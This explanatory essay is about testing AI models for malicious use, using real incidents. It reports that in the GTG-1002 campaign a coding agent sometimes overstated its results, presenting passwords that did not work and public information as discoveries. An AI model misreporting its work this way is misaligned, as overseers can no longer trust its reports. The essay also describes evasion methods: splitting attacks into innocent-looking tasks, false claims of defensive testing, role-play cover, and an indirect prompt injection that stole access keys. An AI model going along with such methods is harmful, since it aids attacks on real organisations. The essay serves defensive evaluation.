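*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of malicious use into three stages. At the plausibility stage, testers find out whether a system can do a harmful task at all, often by red teaming. At the performance stage, they measure how well and how cheaply it does the task, and whether it works better than the tools attackers already have. At the observed-use stage, investigators look for people who actually use the system for that task.

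On observed use, Goldstein and Sastry ask who the attackers are, what they do with the system and how often. In their example, testers fear that terrorists will use a chatbot to design chemical weapons, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. A test of chemistry questions could measure a real ability and still miss the chatbot's use in planning.

Security analysts have anticipated the wrong threat before. According to Goldstein and Sastry, American analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection.

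A prediction can also seem to fail because the number of reported attacks doesn't change. Lukošiūtė and Swanda note that the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. This is evidence against a threat model in which chatbots quickly multiply the number of attacks, but much weaker evidence against one in which fraudsters send the same number of emails and use a chatbot to write them.

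### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the most detailed case for comparison. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. It detected the group in mid-September 2025 and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

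The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to standard hacking tools, most of them open source. Their own software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of the model. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for real security companies and told the model it was helping with defensive testing.

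Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attack. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The reviews mattered because the results sometimes included passwords that didn't work, or public information presented as an important discovery.

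A test that sent single harmful messages to a chat window would have measured almost none of this. Even if Claude had refused 500 blunt requests to break into a company, the campaign could have gone ahead, because the attackers didn't rely on such requests. A test that split the attack into smaller tasks would have come closer, but to match the campaign it would also have needed an agent with hacking tools, a network to attack, and a judge that tried the passwords the model claimed to have stolen. A judge that relied on the model's own account would have counted false claims as successes.

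Part of what happened was foreseeable from Anthropic's capability tests. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a web page with the same title as the report, evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The speed at which those capabilities developed at scale in real use stood out to the company.

Outsiders can check very little of the evidence. In the full report, Anthropic names no victims, doesn't explain how it identified the group, and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could search for. It also doesn't say whether the 80% to 90% is a share of time, tasks or decisions. In its two example timelines, people account for about 1% to 14% of the working time, but their share of tasks or decisions might be different. Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude,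 yet it suggests that other leading models probably show the same patterns. It also advises security teams to try AI for defence, which is a use for its own product.

These are not reasons to think that the campaign didn't happen. But a tester can rely more on the route and the division of tasks, which Anthropic could observe directly, than on the group's identity or the exact degree of automation.

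### What banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides counts for a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| Use of the model | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
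| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Eighty percent of these attackers misused Claude Code, so a test that covers only the chat window would leave out the product most of them misused.

Based on these counts, a representative test would include many more requests for malware than for help inside a victim's network. A conservative test should still cover the kind of activity seen in the 54 accounts in the last row. Their average risk score was 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Anthropic devised the score, which includes the model's contribution to the harm, so some of the difference may come from how the score is defined.

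Guru and colleagues classified what people asked for, not how they worded it, so their counts can't show how often attackers use elaborate jailbreaks rather than ordinary-looking requests. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which cover December 2025 to August 2026, include both.

Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker who was building surveillance malware. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker split the work into smaller sessions and harmless-looking web-development jobs. A Russian buyer of military goods asked for help with mundane price enquiries and tender documents. A Chinese studio ran fake dating profiles using instructions that read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and the model stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

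Other attackers searched for weaknesses much as a red team would. One AI laboratory that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A Russian-speaking criminal placed malicious instructions in another AI company's automated test environment and obtained the access keys stored there. The criminal then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The attack on the test environment was an indirect prompt injection, so testers who include this method are covering an attack that has been used in practice.

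Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical. Testers can use them to find misuse routes that their tests leave out, but counting the cases would not show how common each method is.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, drawing on OpenAI and Google reports up to early 2025, list more modest uses, such as phishing, research on victims, debugging and basic scripting. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware that also appears in one of Anthropic's Russian espionage cases. This gives outside support for Anthropic's description of the method, but not for its account of how much the AI contributed.

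### Misuse that the records miss

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a chatbot in a year. Eight hundred openly ask for help with fraud, and the company detects half of them. The other 200 send requests that look legitimate, and the company detects 5% of them. Its records will contain 400 open fraudsters and 10 careful ones, so careful fraudsters make up 2.4% of the recorded cases but 20% of all the fraudsters. Another year of the same monitoring would double the number of records, but the careful fraudsters' share of them would still be 2.4%.

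If the company knew both detection rates, it could correct the counts. For example, 10 cases caught at a 5% detection rate would mean about 200 actual cases. The company could estimate the rates by asking testers to misuse the product in each style and counting how many the reviewers catch. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether companies' monitoring would catch particular kinds of misuse. Tests with planted accounts would help verify this, but only for methods the testers know about.

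Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which adds another bias. If coding sessions leave more detail than short chats, this rule would raise the share of accounts that misused Claude Code. Changes in monitoring can also be mistaken for changes in attackers. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

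A provider also can't see what attackers do after they switch to a model on their own computers. One consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic could ban the account without stopping the surveillance. In another case, a platform for biologists used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic can't tell from its own logs whether such a user got the answer elsewhere. For models that anyone can download, Goldstein and Sastry suggest that researchers and journalists look for evidence in criminal forums, leaked chats and interviews.

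Some detected cases may not be misuse. Anthropic describes five biology cases involving working scientists but doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. One researcher wanted to develop painkillers from venom, but the same methods could produce paralysing toxins. Anthropic's classifier mostly let this work proceed, as its designers intended. Testers should mark such cases as disputed, as they would a borderline test request.

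### Threats too rare to observe

For the most serious misuse, such as a biological attack, there may be no completed case to compare with the test. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, a decade without one would still be about 90% likely, so the absence of an attack would be very weak evidence that the threat model was wrong. Waiting for the first attack would also mean accepting the deaths it caused. Testers therefore have to model some threats before anyone observes them.

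This argument is sound, but on its own it could justify testing for almost anything. Research on attacking image classifiers is a cautionary example. Lukošiūtė and Swanda count more than 7,700 papers on such attacks that cite one landmark study, but neither they nor Apruzzese and colleagues know of any documented harm from gradient-based attacks.

Testers can reduce the risk of preparing for an imaginary threat by looking for real cases of the steps that would come before the harm. Hospitals and airlines record near misses as well as accidents, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest that people building databases of AI misuse could learn from their approach. Anthropic's biology cases provide some evidence of these earlier steps. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, and hid the region they were working from. Classifiers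 confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. The operator of a platform for biologists regained access within days after Anthropic banned the accounts behind it.

These cases support a threat model in which skilled people want AI help with dangerous biology, will spend weeks on it, and can get around bans. They don't show that anyone would turn the results into a weapon.

### Updating a test from incidents

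A tester who learns of an incident should record it in the terms of their threat model, including the attacker, the route, the requests, the number of attempts and the result. A catalogue of hacking techniques such as ATT&CK leaves too much out. The GTG-1002 campaign used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts in Guru and colleagues' data each used about as many. The campaign stood out because the attackers' software chained the techniques together with little human help, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

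She then marks what her test already covered and adds what was missing. Suppose the company had tested its coding agent only with 500 blunt requests, each sent once.

| Part of the threat model | GTG-1002 | Covered? | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | State-backed group with its own software | No | Skilled testers who can automate their attacks |
| Route | Coding agent connected to hacking tools | No | The same agent and tools on an isolated network |
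| Requests | Technical tasks presented as defensive testing | No | Similar tasks with true and false claims of permission |
| Sequence | Many tasks across several sessions | No | A complete attack divided between sessions and accounts |
| Success | Access to real systems and data | No | Data taken from the test network, checked by a person |

Cases where the claim of permission is true matter because professional security testers make the same requests for legitimate reasons. The tester should also vary the cover story, tools and targets. Otherwise, the developer may train the agent to recognise little beyond this campaign.

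An incident can also fall in a part of the threat model that the test covered. If the test included split tasks and found no failures, but a real attacker succeeded with them, then either the test's search was too weak or its tasks were unlike the attacker's, and adding another row to the table wouldn't fix either problem.

To find out whether the revised test covers new misuse, the tester needs incidents that she didn't use to revise it. She should split the incidents by date, because a random split could put the same group's incidents in both sets. Suppose she revises the test using incidents up to June, while a colleague withholds 20 later ones. If the revised test covers 14 of the 20 (70%), the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%. She should also check how many of the 20 the old test covers. If it covers 13, the revision made little difference.

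Anthropic's later cases allow a rough version of this check for GTG-1002. In November 2025, Anthropic predicted that similar attacks would spread. In its September 2026 report, it says that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working, helped by software that anyone can download. This is modest support for the prediction, since Anthropic also selected the cases.

A tester who had added the GTG-1002 cases to her test in 2025 would have been better prepared for a hacktivist who used AI agents against European political parties in spring 2026. But she would have had no reason, from the GTG-1002 report, to expect the hacktivist to use stolen access keys for a month and hide among the traffic of the keys' legitimate owners. She should now add stolen keys to the test.

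### Sharing real attack traffic

Outside testers can rarely follow this procedure in full, because companies keep most incidents in private logs. The companies have good reasons to do so, since the logs may contain victims' stolen data, working attacks, and conversations with people whom reviewers wrongly suspected. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and some biological agents.

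Sometimes the provider has no log to share. The platform for biologists used a service with zero data retention, so the provider kept no record of the content. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. Goldstein and Sastry point out that closer monitoring can infringe on users' privacy, and call for research into ways to reduce the conflict between the two.

They also suggest letting companies report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party, which would encourage voluntary reporting. If every company used the same categories, researchers could compare cases between providers. The third party could also hold the collection of real attacks that Kaur wants. It might publicly release counts, as Guru and colleagues did for Anthropic, and give approved testers requests rewritten to remove names and dangerous details.

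Rewriting the logs would remove some of the spelling and phrasing that a realistic test needs. To check exact wording, the tester could instead send her test requests to the company. Its staff would compare them with the original logs and tell her what share of known attacks resembled any of them.
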